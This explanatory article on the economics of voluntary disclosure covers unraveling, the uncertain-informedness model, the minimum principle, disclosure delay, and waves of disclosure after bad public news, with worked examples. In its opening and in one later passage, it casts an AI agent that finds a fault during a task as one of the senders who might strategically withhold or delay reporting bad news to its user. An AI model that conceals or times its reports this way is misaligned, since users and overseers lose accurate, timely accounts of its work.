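# When to disclose: the timing of voluntary disclosure when nobody knows when the sender learned the news

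## Why does silence not always give bad news away?

Voluntary disclosure, a topic in information economics, concerns people who hold evidence that others would like to see, and who can withhold it but cannot forge it. The standard example is a company manager with an internal forecast of the year's earnings. The manager may publish the forecast or withhold it, and investors set the share price based on what they see, including when they see nothing. A seller with an inspection report faces the same choice, as does an AI agent that finds a fault halfway through a long task and has a user to report to. Economists worked out the basic theory around 1980 for a party that everyone knows to be informed. From the mid-1980s they turned to a harder case, in which outsiders cannot tell whether there is anything to disclose. The question of timing grows out of that case, because if outsiders don't know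 when the news arrived, its holder can withhold bad news for a while and later present it as new.

The simplest version has one date and two parties, a sender and a receiver. The sender may hold a piece of news with value v, a number between 0 and 1. In the worked examples, every value is equally likely, so the average is 0.5. The receiver tries to estimate v correctly, while the sender wants the estimate to be as high as possible, whatever the truth. A share price usually stands in for the estimate, since competing investors pay what they expect the company to be worth. The sender chooses only whether to show the evidence or stay silent.

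The evidence is verifiable, meaning the sender can withhold it but cannot fake it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, justify this assumption by the large penalties a sender would face if a reported signal turned out to be untrue. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, derives it from sellers' use of warranties. If buyers can check a claim afterwards for free, an honest seller will back it with a warranty, so buyers can treat a claim without one as if the seller had said nothing.

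An equilibrium here consists of a rule for which news the sender shows and the estimate the receiver forms on seeing nothing (the non-disclosure belief). The rule must be the sender's best choice given that estimate, and the estimate must be right on average given the rule. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, adds that the receiver must respond sensibly to any evidence the sender shows. Without that condition, there is an odd equilibrium in which the receiver would ignore any report and the sender makes only uninformative ones.

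### Unraveling

If the receiver knows that the sender has the news, silence reveals that the news is bad. Grossman illustrates this with a monopolist who sells boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds between zero and 100 apples, and they know that the seller knows the number. If the label reads "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to disclose the true number.

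If v is uniform and every sender stays silent, the receiver's estimate is 0.5, so every sender with news above 0.5 would do better by showing it. Once they do, the silent senders are those between 0 and 0.5. The receiver's estimate of a silent sender's news falls to 0.25, and everyone above 0.25 now wants to disclose. The estimate then falls to 0.125, then to 0.0625, and it stops falling only at 0. Economists call this unraveling. The rounds are a way of finding the equilibrium and don't have to take place. Grossman stresses that buyers need no past experience with the seller and only have to work out which sellers would gain from saying nothing.

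Milgrom reaches the same result in what he calls a persuasion game, where a salesman holds several pieces of data and may make any true statement about them, however vague. The salesman could always disclose everything, so whatever he says instead must leave the buyer with an estimate of quality at least as high as the full data would justify. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. Because they are also right on average, they are never too high either, so a vague statement conveys as much about quality as full disclosure would. In this equilibrium the buyer shows "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman holds back is unfavourable.

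Silence gives bad news away only under several conditions. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Not Only What But also When*, name three: everyone knows that the sender is informed, disclosure costs nothing, and the information is verifiable. Other conditions are less explicit. Grossman's buyers are all alike, so the seller knows which facts will raise the price. The receiver must also be able to absorb everything the sender could disclose; Milgrom shows that a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of observations may get just the most flattering ones. Finally, the receiver must be suspicious of silence. A receiver who infers nothing from it, and keeps pricing it at 0.5, stops the cascade after its first step. If all these conditions hold, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against lying.

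Companies do withhold information, so later theorists looked for which condition to drop. Guttman and colleagues describe two main lines of work. The first makes disclosure costly. Suppose disclosure costs the sender 0.1, and the receiver knows that the sender is informed. A sender at the cut-off x gets x − 0.1 by disclosing and x/2 by staying silent. These are equal at x = 0.2, so the worst fifth of the news stays hidden even though everybody knows that it exists. The second makes the receiver unsure whether the sender has any news.

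### A sender who may know nothing

Silence does not always give bad news away because investors may not know whether a manager has any news. Ronald Dye, an accounting theorist, gave this as one of two explanations for withheld forecasts in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). He considered forecasts that would move a company's share price without changing its future earnings. Such forecasts don't give competitors anything they can use, so the usual worry about rivals does not explain why managers withhold them. Milgrom had noticed the same possibility in 1981. In his model, the buyer can in effect check the statement "I have reported everything I know", but he suggested, without pursuing it, a model in which the amount of data is random and the buyer cannot verify it. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed Dye's explanation further in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information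 Endowment of Managers*. In their model, investors who hear nothing cannot tell whether the manager is uninformed or has bad news, so disclosure is only partial.

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) gives the example of a doctoral student who sends a paper to a journal before going on the academic job market. She tells prospective employers if the journal invites a revision, but may keep quiet if it rejects the paper. Employers who hear nothing cannot tell whether the journal rejected the paper, has not replied, or was never sent it. The model depends on the student being able to show a decision letter if she has one, but being unable to prove that she has none.

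Let p be the probability that the sender is informed. An uninformed sender has nothing to show and stays silent. An informed sender discloses the news if it is at least as good as what silence is worth. So whatever silence is worth, an informed sender discloses news at or above some disclosure threshold x and withholds the rest.

Now take the receiver's side. The silent senders are a mixture. A share 1 − p of all senders know nothing, and the receiver's best estimate for them is the prior average of 0.5. A share p·x know something worse than x, and since their news lies evenly between 0 and x, its average is x/2. The value of silence is the weighted average of the two groups:

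[(1 − p)·½ + p·x·(x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

A sender whose news sits exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between speaking and silence, so this expression has to equal x. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

p·x² + 2(1 − p)·x − (1 − p) = 0.

Write s for the square root of 1 − p. The positive solution is x = (s − s²)/(1 − s²), which simplifies to

x = s/(1 + s).

Substituting this back into the mixture shows that the overall chance that the receiver hears nothing is s, and the share of silences that hide bad news is 1 − s.

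| Probability p that the sender is informed | Disclosure threshold x | Chance of silence | Share of silences that hide news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no silence |

The row for p = 0.75 is easy to check by hand. A quarter of senders know nothing and are worth 0.5 on average. Another quarter have news below one third, worth one sixth on average, and stay silent. Because the two groups are the same size, their combined average is one third, which is the threshold. The remaining half disclose.

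The same row shows that the uninformed senders lose from the concealment. They would be worth 0.5 if they could prove their ignorance, but they get one third. The concealing senders are worth one sixth on average and also get one third, so their total gain equals the uninformed senders' total loss. The receiver loses nothing on average. DeMarzo and colleagues point out that the expected price equals the value everyone expected at the outset, because the market allows for hidden results when it prices silence.

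The threshold also falls rather slowly as p rises. When the receiver is 99 percent sure that the sender is informed, informed senders still hide the worst 9 percent of the news. A 1 percent doubt allows this much concealment because of the square root in the formula. Concealment as a share of all cases, s(1 − s), peaks at one in four when p = 0.75. Fewer senders have anything to hide at lower p, while at higher p the receiver judges silence so harshly that most informed senders disclose.

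*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) models the uncertainty about whether Dye's sender is informed as a random cost of disclosure. The cost is zero with the probability that the sender is informed and infinite otherwise. A sender with an infinite cost never discloses, and neither does an uninformed one, so a single model covers both ignorance and cost as reasons why unraveling fails.

### The minimum principle

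Of all the disclosure rules a sender could follow, the equilibrium threshold rule makes silence worth least, and this holds well beyond the uniform case. Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010) prove the result in Proposition 1 of *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, and the proof needs no calculus.

In equilibrium, the silent senders are the uninformed and the informed whose news is below x, and their average value is x. The uninformed have nothing to disclose, so they stay silent under any rule. A different disclosure rule can therefore change the group only by hiding some news better than x, which adds above-average members, or by revealing some news worse than x, which removes below-average ones. Each change raises the average, so silence is worth more than x under any other rule.

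When p = 0.75, the value of silence falls and then rises as the disclosure threshold increases. Silence is worth 0.5 under full disclosure, 0.35 if the sender discloses everything above 0.2, one third at its lowest, 0.35 again if the sender discloses only what is above 0.5, and 0.5 with no disclosure. Kartik and colleagues explain this curve by two opposing effects of a higher threshold. Silence is more likely to be concealment, which lowers the estimate, but the hidden news is better on average, which raises it. The two effects balance where the threshold equals the value of silence. This also rules out a second equilibrium, since each of the two would have to make silence worth strictly less than the other does.

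*Damages and Materiality* (2024) credits the "minimum principle" to Adam Ostaszewski and Miles Gietzmann, who published it in 2008. Under this principle, the receiver always interprets silence as unfavourably as the facts allow. DeMarzo and colleagues read it as a broad generalisation of unraveling, which seems right. If the sender certainly has the news, the receiver takes silence to mean the worst possible news, so all news is disclosed. If the sender may know nothing, even the most suspicious receiver has to allow for the possibility that the sender has no news to disclose.

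DeMarzo and colleagues also extend the principle to a sender who privately picks which test to run before deciding whether to show the result. Suppose two free tests both reveal v exactly, but one yields a result half the time and the other nine times in ten. If investors expect the unreliable test, they price silence at 0.41. A sender who secretly runs the reliable one has more chances of good news and can still get 0.41 by staying silent when the news is bad, which raises the average price from 0.50 to 0.57. So the unreliable test cannot be the equilibrium choice. Once investors expect the reliable test, they price silence at 0.24, and the average returns to 0.50. The sender ends up choosing the test that makes silence worth least.

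Acharya and colleagues state their result in a form that can be applied to a model with many dates. Some informed managers have no choice about disclosure, because the news is public anyway or is too costly to hide, and these managers do not affect the disclosure threshold. The threshold depends on the number of managers who could be hiding something relative to the number who know nothing, and on what each group's news is worth. The two groups can differ, as long as the uninformed are worth at least as much on average as the informed who have a choice, so that a manager with bad news may gain by passing for uninformed. Allowing the groups to differ matters in a model with many dates, because the informed managers who are still silent after a month are no longer a random sample of those who started.

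In the one-date game, p is fixed and the sender speaks at that date or never. But the doctoral student's excuse that "the journal has not replied" is less believable in the twelfth month than in the first. If the receiver puts the chance that the sender is informed at one half, the threshold is 0.41, and a sender with news worth 0.30 stays quiet. At nine tenths, the threshold is 0.24, and the same sender would speak. When news arrives at a random date, p rises from the lower figure to the higher as time passes. The formula gives the threshold in each situation, but it does not show whether this sender discloses as soon as the threshold drops to 0.30 or waits longer in the hope of something better.

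## When does a sender speak if nobody knows when it learned the news?

A sender with news worth 0.30 discloses it on the day the threshold falls to 0.30. Waiting longer gains the sender nothing, provided that no outside news can raise the receiver's estimate. Acharya and colleagues prove this for a model in which the sender learns one piece of news at a random date. The news has a value v that is fixed from the start and doesn't depend on when it is disclosed. The sender faces no direct penalty for delay and cannot retract a disclosure. The receiver never observes when the news arrives and knows only p(t), the probability that the sender is informed by date t.

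With many dates, the sender cares about the receiver's estimate at every date. Acharya and colleagues assume that a manager's pay at each moment rises with the share price at that moment, and they allow almost any weighting of one date against another. In their model, a manager who cares mostly about this week's price follows the same disclosure rule as one who cares mostly about next year's.

### Why the threshold falls

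Because p(t) only rises, the receiver lowers the estimate as the silence continues, and an informed sender becomes willing to disclose worse news.

Because the threshold falls over time, the receiver doesn't need to keep track of when silent senders might have learned their news. Suppose the threshold has fallen to 0.25 by day 22. A sender who learned on day 3 that its news was worth 0.35 kept quiet then, but spoke once the threshold fell below 0.35. The informed senders who are still silent on day 22 are exactly those with news below 0.25, whether they learned it on day 3 or day 22. The same senders would be silent in the one-date game with p set at its day-22 value. This holds for any day, so the one-date formula gives the threshold at every date.

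The sender has no reason to wait once the threshold falls to v. Before then, the receiver's estimate of a silent sender is above v, so the sender gains each day by withholding the news. Afterwards the estimate is below v and can only fall, so waiting has no option value and the sender loses on each further day of silence, however the days are weighted. The sender gains from the earlier delay because the receiver doesn't know that the news has arrived.

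Acharya and colleagues show that the falling threshold is the only equilibrium, which rules out self-fulfilling delay. In such a delay, everyone would expect senders to hold even good news until the end of the quarter, so silence before then would not suggest bad news, and holding back might become worthwhile. But a sender who stays silent when disclosing would be worth more today must expect silence to be worth more than v at some later date. At the date when silence is worth the most, nobody has a reason to wait longer, so the threshold must equal the value of silence, which the one-date formula determines. The formula gives lower values at later dates, and by the minimum principle silence today is already worth at least today's formula value. Silence therefore cannot reach the higher value the sender was waiting for.

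### Day 8, day 22, day 44

Suppose that news arrives at a constant rate mu, so that a sender who knows nothing this morning has the same chance of learning something today as on any other day. The probability of being informed by date t is then p(t) = 1 − exp(−mu·t), and the average arrival time is 1/mu. In the one-date threshold s/(1 + s), the square root s of 1 − p now equals exp(−mu·t/2), which gives

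x(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(mu·t/2)).

The threshold starts at 0.5, the average value, because at date 0 nobody suspects a silent sender of anything. News above 0.5 therefore comes out as soon as it arrives. For worse news, setting x(t) equal to v and solving for t gives the date at which the sender becomes willing to speak:

t = (2/mu) · ln((1 − v)/v).

If the news arrives after that date, the sender discloses it on arrival. The table gives the dates for a mean arrival time of 10 days, so mu is 0.1 per day.

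| Value of the news | Earliest disclosure | Chance that the sender has learned it by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | on arrival | |
| 0.4 | day 8 | 56% |
| 0.25 | day 22 | 89% |
| 0.1 | day 44 | 99% |
| 0.01 | day 92 | 99.99% |

Within a row, the disclosure date does not depend on when the sender learned the news. Two senders with news worth 0.25 both disclose it on day 22, even if one learned it on day 1 and the other on day 20. The sender who learned it on day 1 benefits from an average estimate of 0.37 over the 22 days, although the true value was 0.25 throughout.

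Senders hold very bad news for a long time. Near the bottom of the range, they hold news that is ten times worse for roughly 46 days longer, and the delay has no upper limit. About 61 percent of senders disclose their news on arrival, either because it is good or because it came after the threshold had fallen below it. The other 39 percent wait 26 days on average.

All these dates scale with the average arrival time the receiver expects. If the receiver believes news takes 20 days to arrive on average, the waits double, to about 16, 44 and 88 days for the first three values below 0.5. A sender who learns unusually fast faces the same threshold as everyone else and can hide bad news for longer, so a sender would benefit from a reputation for learning slowly.

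### The price under silence

The share price falls as long as the company stays silent. In the example, the daily fall is about 0.0125 at the start, 0.009 around day 22 and 0.0045 around day 44.

A manager who has been withholding bad news discloses it when the price has fallen to the value it reveals, so the price stops falling but does not jump. If the manager has just learned the news, the value it reveals can be anywhere above the threshold, and the price jumps up to that value. Disclosure never lowers the price, but this result assumes that v is fixed. *Disclosing a Random Walk* (Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz, 2024) finds that when the company's value keeps changing, managers sometimes release news that lowers the price.

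Investors can therefore recognise delayed news, because a disclosure that leaves the price unchanged is almost certainly old, while one that raises the price is new. This doesn't help them in the baseline model, where the value is fixed and old evidence about it is as good as new. Age does matter once the underlying facts can change, which is the case Kolb and Zhou (2026) study in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps*.

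Investors do not overpay on average, even though the price drifts down. On day 22 the price is 0.25. The chance that fresh news comes out that day is 2.5 percent, and when it does, the price rises on average by 0.375, to the midpoint between 0.25 and 1. The expected gain is therefore about 0.009, the same as the fall on a day without disclosure. Shareholders have many small losses and an occasional large gain, a pattern statisticians call positive skewness.

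Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2016), in *The Sound of Silence*, find the same drift and jumps in a model where the company's value changes between two compulsory reports. Each disclosure raises the valuation, which then decays during silence. For a given rate of news arrival, the proportional decay is fastest at the start, because uncertainty shrinks as the next compulsory report approaches.

Individual share returns do show positive skewness on average. Acharya and colleagues cite work going back to 1979 and add data on companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange from 1998 to 2007. They divide each day's return by the share's recent volatility and find that most of the unusually large moves are upward. They also cite a 1988 study by Maureen McNichols, an accounting researcher, who found less positive skewness around earnings announcements than at other times. The model predicts this because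 managers have little discretion over announcements they must make.

This is fairly weak evidence for the model. A share can more than double but cannot lose more than its whole value, and that alone tends to make returns positively skewed. In an earlier version of the paper, Acharya and colleagues say that further work would have to separate their explanation from others based on trading frictions. The comparison with earnings announcements is more informative because the limit on losses is the same in both periods.

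### If the news may never arrive

All news comes out eventually in the example because p(t) approaches 1. Acharya and colleagues assume this when they let news arrive at random dates. The assumption is reasonable for a company's annual earnings, which the manager is bound to learn, but less so for an inspection that may turn up nothing or an AI agent looking for a fault that may not exist. In such cases, the receiver can't rule out an innocent explanation however long the silence lasts.

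Suppose that news never arrives in one case out of four and arrives as before in the other three. Then p(t) always stays below 0.75, so the threshold never falls below one third, its level in the one-date game with p = 0.75. Senders therefore never disclose news worse than one third.

The cap also delays news that does come out. The receiver becomes suspicious more slowly, so the sender holds news worth 0.4 until about day 14 instead of day 8. For news worth 0.35, just above the cut-off, a modest chance that there is nothing to report delays disclosure from day 12 to day 29.

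Requiring some managers to disclose has a similar effect on the rest. Suppose that half of all informed managers must report at once, with the overall arrival rate unchanged. A larger share of the silent managers then know nothing, which makes it easier for informed managers who can stay silent to hide their news. In the example, a manager who can still hide news worth 0.25 does so until day 28, six days longer than before. Disclosure still increases overall, because the managers who must report hide nothing.

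### Delay without clustering

In the baseline model with a constant arrival rate, disclosures are more spread out over time than the arrivals of news. The chance that a sender is still silent at date t is s = exp(−mu·t/2), so disclosure occurs at the constant rate mu/2, half the rate at which news arrives. If the average arrival time is 10 days, the average disclosure time is 20 days. The table shows outcomes for 100 senders who learn their news independently.

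| Period | Senders who learn their news | Senders who disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1–10 | 63 | 39 |
| Days 11–20 | 23 | 24 |
| Days 21–30 | 9 | 14 |
| Days 31–40 | 3 | 9 |
| After day 40 | 2 | 14 |

Each day, about 5 percent of the senders who are still silent disclose. This rate stays constant because two changes offset each other. As time passes, a smaller share of silent senders is uninformed, so fresh news becomes rarer. Meanwhile, a larger share holds old news, which they disclose as the threshold falls. All the news disclosed on day 0 is fresh, but half is old by day 22 and four fifths by day 44. Because the threshold falls steadily, old news comes out gradually.

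The exact balance depends on the arrival rate being constant. In the earlier version of their paper, Acharya and colleagues plot a case in which the probability of being informed rises linearly to one on a known final date. When values are uniformly distributed, 32 percent of senders disclose in the last tenth of the period, although only 10 percent of the news arrives then. Disclosures bunch in this case, but investors can predict the date from the start, so the case cannot explain why companies would release bad news together at an unexpected moment.

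Assuming that the whole industry is doing badly doesn't help either if everyone knows this from the start, because a weak industry releases its news at the same pace as a strong one, only at lower prices. Acharya and colleagues show that shifting or stretching the range of possible values leaves the probability of disclosure at each date unchanged. Suppose that values run from 0 to 0.5 instead of from 0 to 1. Both news and silence are then worth half as much, and a sender with news halfway up the bottom half of the range still waits until day 22.

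The baseline model does not explain how stock indices move. If companies' news were independent, the upward jumps in individual shares would mostly average out, leaving the index with a slight positive skewness. In the New York data, however, the index's largest moves tend to be downward, the opposite of the pattern for individual shares. Some common event must push many prices down on the same day, but in the baseline each sender responds only to its own news and the passage of time.

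## Why does bad public news set off a wave of disclosures?

Bad public news sets off a wave of disclosures because managers who expect an outside announcement have a reason to hold back news they would otherwise have disclosed. Good public news might raise the price of a silent company above the value the manager can prove, and a manager who has already disclosed cannot benefit from that. If the public news is bad, the price of silent companies falls below the value many of these managers can prove, and those managers all disclose on the same day. Acharya and colleagues work out this mechanism for a company whose value is related to the public news but whose manager learns that value at an unrelated time, so disclosures cluster even though managers do not learn their news in clusters. The result requires that managers could have disclosed before the public news came out.

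### When the public news comes first

When bad public news comes out before the manager has any chance to disclose, it has two opposing effects on disclosure. Investors lower the price of a silent company, which makes a manager more willing to disclose any given value. But the company's own value is also probably lower, so fewer managers have a value to disclose that is above even the lower price. Acharya and colleagues prove that the two effects cancel exactly, which they call an irrelevance result.

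Write Y for the public news, and suppose that it moves the range of possible company values without changing the shape of the distribution:

v = m(Y) + σ(Y)·Z,

where m(Y) is the average value given the news, σ(Y) sets how widely values spread around it, and Z is a random part of the company's value that has nothing to do with Y. Once everyone has seen Y, the only thing left to disclose is Z. If z* is the threshold of the one-date game in Z, the threshold for v is m(Y) + σ(Y)·z*, and the manager discloses when Z is above z*, whatever Y was. Public news that comes first therefore only shifts or stretches the range of values, which leaves the disclosure rate unchanged at every date, as in the baseline model.

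Most of what follows uses one numerical example. The public news Y is either 0 (bad) or 0.6 (good), with equal probability. The company is worth Y plus a uniform draw between 0 and 1, and the manager is informed from the start with probability 3/4. If the public news comes first, the disclosure threshold is 1/3 after bad news and 0.933 after good news. In both cases, two thirds of informed managers disclose.

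### The option value of waiting

Now let the manager speak before the public news, after it, or never. A manager who discloses v today fixes the price at v from then on. A manager who stays silent gets today's price under silence, P₀, and later chooses between disclosing v and accepting the new price under silence, P₁(Y). Let w be the weight the manager puts on the period after the news relative to the period before. Disclosing today is better if

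v − P₀ > w · E[max(P₁(Y) − v, 0)].

The left side is the immediate gain from disclosing, and the right side is the option value of waiting. The manager calculates the option value using everything v suggests about Y. This value includes only the cases in which silence turns out to be worth more than v, because in the other cases the manager can disclose after the news and lose nothing further.

A manager whose value is P₀ gains nothing by disclosing today and may gain by waiting, so the early threshold must be higher than P₀. The minimum principle implies that P₀ is in turn higher than the threshold would be if no public news were coming. The prospect of public news therefore delays disclosure.

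The weights the manager puts on the price at different dates now matter, although they had no effect in the baseline model. A manager who cares mainly about the price before the announcement has little reason to wait, so caring less about later prices leads to more early disclosure. Acharya and colleagues point out that this complicates the common view that short-sighted managers hide more.

### The example with a chance to speak first

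Suppose the period after the news counts about 16.2 times as much as the period before, as it would if the announcement were five days away and the manager cared equally about each of those days and the 81 days that follow. In equilibrium, only managers with values above 0.9 disclose early. Checking this requires three prices.

Before the news, two groups of companies are silent. The uninformed ones make up 25 percent of all companies and are worth 0.8 on average. The informed ones worth less than 0.9 make up 45 percent of all companies and are worth 0.525 on average. The price of a silent company is the weighted average of the two, 0.623.

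After bad news, the disclosure threshold and the price of a silent company are both one third, the same as when the news came first. The managers who disclosed early all had values above 0.9, so they would have disclosed after the bad news anyway. Disclosing early therefore doesn't change which companies are silent at the end.

After good news, the uninformed companies are worth 1.1 on average. The silent informed ones are worth between 0.6 and 0.9, or 0.75 on average, and they account for 22.5 percent of companies. The price of a silent company is 0.934. Every manager still holding news runs a company worth less than that, so nobody discloses.

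A manager whose company is worth exactly 0.9 is indifferent between disclosing today and waiting. Disclosing today raises the price by 0.277. Waiting helps only if the news is good, which has a chance of one half at this value, and the gain is then 0.034. The expected gain is therefore 0.017, and multiplying it by 16.2 gives 0.277. Managers with higher values gain more from disclosing now and less from waiting, so they disclose. Those with values between 0.6 and 0.9 gain less from disclosing now and more from waiting, so they stay silent. Managers with values below 0.6 already know that the public news will be bad, because no company is worth so little after good news. The announcement can't help them, but they also stay silent because their companies are worth less than today's price of 0.623.

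If no public news were coming, the threshold would be 0.563. Companies therefore hide values between 0.563 and 0.9 for now because they expect the announcement. The table shows the outcome for 100 companies in each case.

| | Bad public news | Good public news |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose before the news | 7.5 | 52.5 |
| Disclose right after the news | 42.5 | 0 |
| Informed and still silent | 25 | 22.5 |
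| Uninformed | 25 | 25 |

After bad news, every informed manager with a value between one third and 0.9 discloses at once. None of them learned anything about their own company that day that they hadn't known from the start.

The table also shows why the effects no longer cancel. Most companies in the good state disclosed before the announcement, while most informed managers in the bad state were still withholding their news. The threshold falls after bad news in both versions of the game, but this is the only version in which managers have been withholding news that they then disclose.

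The total amount of disclosure changes much less than its timing. In the bad state, two thirds of informed managers eventually disclose, the same share as when the public news came first. In the good state the share is 70 percent, because managers with values between 0.9 and about 0.93 disclosed early and would have done better to wait. Acharya and colleagues conclude that outside news raises the eventual disclosure rate, but that result relies on their assumption that values and news are normally distributed. In this example, outside news lowers the rate from 72 to 68 percent of informed managers.

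### The three theorems and the blackout

Theorem I covers managers who are either informed at the start or never. They disclose at the start or right after the public news, and they disclose after the news only if it is worse than some cut-off. Below the cut-off, worse news makes disclosure more likely. The example has only two possible announcements, one on each side of the cut-off.

In the other two theorems, managers learn their news at random dates, as in the baseline model. This random timing adds an information blackout before a scheduled announcement. The gain from disclosing today lasts only until the announcement, so it shrinks as the date approaches. But disclosing also means giving up the chance of a higher price afterwards, and that loss doesn't shrink, so at some point before the announcement it becomes better to wait.

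In the example, the early threshold would be about 0.87 if the announcement were ten days away, 0.90 at five days and 0.92 at two days. It would never exceed 0.933, because even the good news cannot make silence worth more than that to a manager at the threshold. A manager with a value of 1.2 therefore has no reason to wait. The blackout is complete only if the public news could be good enough to lift the price under silence above any value the manager might hold. The normal distribution meets this condition because it has no upper limit, and Acharya and colleagues find that the threshold then rises without limit as the date approaches. Before real announcements, probably most managers wait and those with exceptional news disclose anyway.

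Under Theorem II, the probability of an immediate disclosure when the public news arrives is always positive, so there is no longer a cut-off above which nobody responds. Managers who learned their own news during the blackout have been holding even very good values, and some of them disclose as soon as the announcement is over, whatever its content. The probability still falls steadily as the public news gets better, so bad news sets off more disclosures.

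Theorem III concerns the days after the announcement. The threshold keeps falling as p(t) rises, as in the baseline, and sufficiently good public news slows the disclosures that follow. Suppose that managers in the example go on learning their news after the announcement and that the early threshold is still 0.9. After bad news, the threshold falls from one third, and managers just below it disclose one after another. After good news, it falls from about 0.93, but the managers who were informed early and had values between 0.9 and 0.93 have already disclosed. No manager who was silent before the announcement has a reason to disclose until the threshold reaches 0.9, which happens when p(t) rises from 0.75 to about 0.82. From then on, the public news does not affect the rate of disclosure.

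Acharya and colleagues argue that the same pattern appears when a manager's pay depends on how well the company does compared with its industry, rather than on its absolute share price. When the industry does well, a given company value looks less impressive, so a manager who has already disclosed may still regret it. The theorems also apply directly when the public news is another company's compulsory earnings announcement, though the case is harder to analyse if that company chooses its own date.

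### When waiting is worth little

The blackout depends on the announcement date being known. Suppose instead that the chance of an announcement on the next day is always the same, however long everyone has waited (an exponential distribution). A manager who stays silent for one more day accepts another day at the low price in return for one day's chance that good news arrives. If the manager also discounts the future at a constant rate, this trade-off is the same every day, so the threshold does not rise. In the example, with an average wait of five days and a discount rate of 1/81 per day, the threshold stays at about 0.9 until the news arrives. If managers are still learning, the threshold drifts down as p(t) rises.

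An unscheduled event can still set off a wave of disclosures. Managers withhold more than they would if no news were possible, then disclose what they have withheld when bad news arrives. The only difference from a scheduled event is that managers don't grow quieter in the final days before the news.

The option to wait has no value if the public news is unrelated to the company's value, because the price under silence won't react to it. The same is true if the news will reveal the company's value exactly, because the later price will equal that value whether or not the manager discloses, so only the price before the announcement matters to the manager. In both cases, the early disclosure threshold is the same as it would be without public news. Acharya and colleagues give an example with normally distributed values, a manager who is informed nine times in ten, and a weight of 30 on the period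 after the news. The threshold is higher when the correlation between the news and the company's value is intermediate than when it is zero or perfect. Managers therefore delay most when public news reveals part of what investors want to know about the company's value but leaves them uncertain about the rest.

### Skewness and falling markets

The model gives different predictions for ordinary days and announcement days. Before the public news, returns are positively skewed, as in the baseline. In the example, each company's price starts at 0.8. It jumps to about 1.21 on average for the 30 percent that disclose early and slips to 0.623 for the other 70 percent.

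Acharya and colleagues predict that price changes on the day of the news will be negatively skewed. Very good public news has a weakened effect on prices, because many of the companies it concerns have already disclosed their good values and their prices no longer depend on it. Very bad news has almost its full effect, since few of the companies it concerns have disclosed. In the example, 92.5 percent of prices can still change when bad news comes, compared with 47.5 percent when good news comes. The example cannot reproduce the negative skewness, because with two equally likely announcements and prices that are right on average, the average fall across all companies has to equal the average rise. Both are 0.148. The skewness appears when the news can take many values, as in their calculations with normal distributions.

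This helps explain the downward jumps in stock indices, which the baseline model could not explain. Public news reaches many silent companies at once, so the falls it causes do not average out across companies.

The same asymmetry implies that shares should move together more closely in falling markets than in rising ones. Acharya and colleagues cite Andrew Ang and Joseph Chen, who in 2002 found this pattern in American shares, especially for extreme falls. The difference was larger for small companies and for shares that had recently done badly. Managers of small companies may find it easier to choose their timing because fewer investors are watching, and companies that have done badly are more likely to be holding back bad news. Both findings fit the model, though data on returns don't show what managers knew or when.

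Volatility should also rise after bad public news. In the example, informed companies that disclose after bad news have prices between one third and 0.9, while all the companies still silent after good news have the same price of 0.934. Researchers have long observed that volatility rises when share prices fall. In a rival explanation, which Campbell and Hentschel formalised in 1992, volatility rises first, investors demand a higher return for the extra risk, and prices fall as a result. Acharya and colleagues argue that this mechanism would make market returns negatively skewed and individual returns less so, but would not give individual returns the positive skewness they actually have. This is a reasonable point in favour of the disclosure model, although both mechanisms could operate at once.

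### When the public news may be false

Acharya and colleagues assume that investors know how closely the public news is related to the company's value. But outside reports can also be wrong. *With a Grain of Salt* (Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman, 2023) mentions a false statement in November 2022 that the drug maker Eli Lilly would give away its insulin. The statement cost the company an estimated 15 billion dollars in market value. In the paper's model, a report either gives the company's value exactly or is pure noise, and nobody can tell which. The probability that the report is true does not depend on whether the manager is informed.

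Early disclosure still falls when such a report is on its way. Libgober and colleagues prove that the early threshold is higher than without the report, and they calculate that, for uniformly distributed values, it rises as the report becomes more trustworthy. The finding that fully revealing news leaves the threshold unchanged rests on a different assumption about the manager's pay. In Libgober and colleagues' main model, investors set the price only once, after the report, so a silent manager doesn't suffer a low price in the meantime. When the price can adjust at each date, the threshold comes down but remains above the level without a report.

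A better report can also lower the price of a silent company. Suppose that company values are uniform between 0 and 1, the manager is informed with probability 3/4, and the report is true half the time and noise otherwise. If managers can speak only before the report, they disclose values above 0.36. A silent company is then priced at 0.351 after a report just below 0.36, but at 0.342 after one just above. Investors reason that an informed manager with a value above 0.36 would already have disclosed it, so the higher report is more likely to be noise.

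The irrelevance result no longer holds after this change, because a report that may be true or false singles out one value as especially likely, rather than only moving the range of possible values. Suppose that the report comes first and the manager can respond. The disclosure threshold is 0.17 after a report of 0.1 and 0.51 after a report of 0.9, so a manager with a value of 0.4 would disclose only after the bad report. Libgober and colleagues say that unfavourable news encourages disclosure in this sense. But across all informed managers, 75 percent disclose after the good report and 41 percent after the bad one, because half of those who face a report of 0.9 have companies worth 0.9, which is above the threshold. A researcher who counted disclosures would therefore see more of them after good reports, even though each manager becomes less willing to disclose.

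The wave after bad news depends on the manager being able to disclose before the report, so a fairer test allows that. The values are still uniform, the report is still unreliable, and the period after the report again counts 16.2 times as much as the period before it. The early threshold is then about 0.45, compared with one third if no report were coming. The next table shows what happens after the report.

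| Report | Threshold after the report | Share of informed managers who disclose right after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 55% |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 2% |
| above 0.7 | above 0.45 | 0 |

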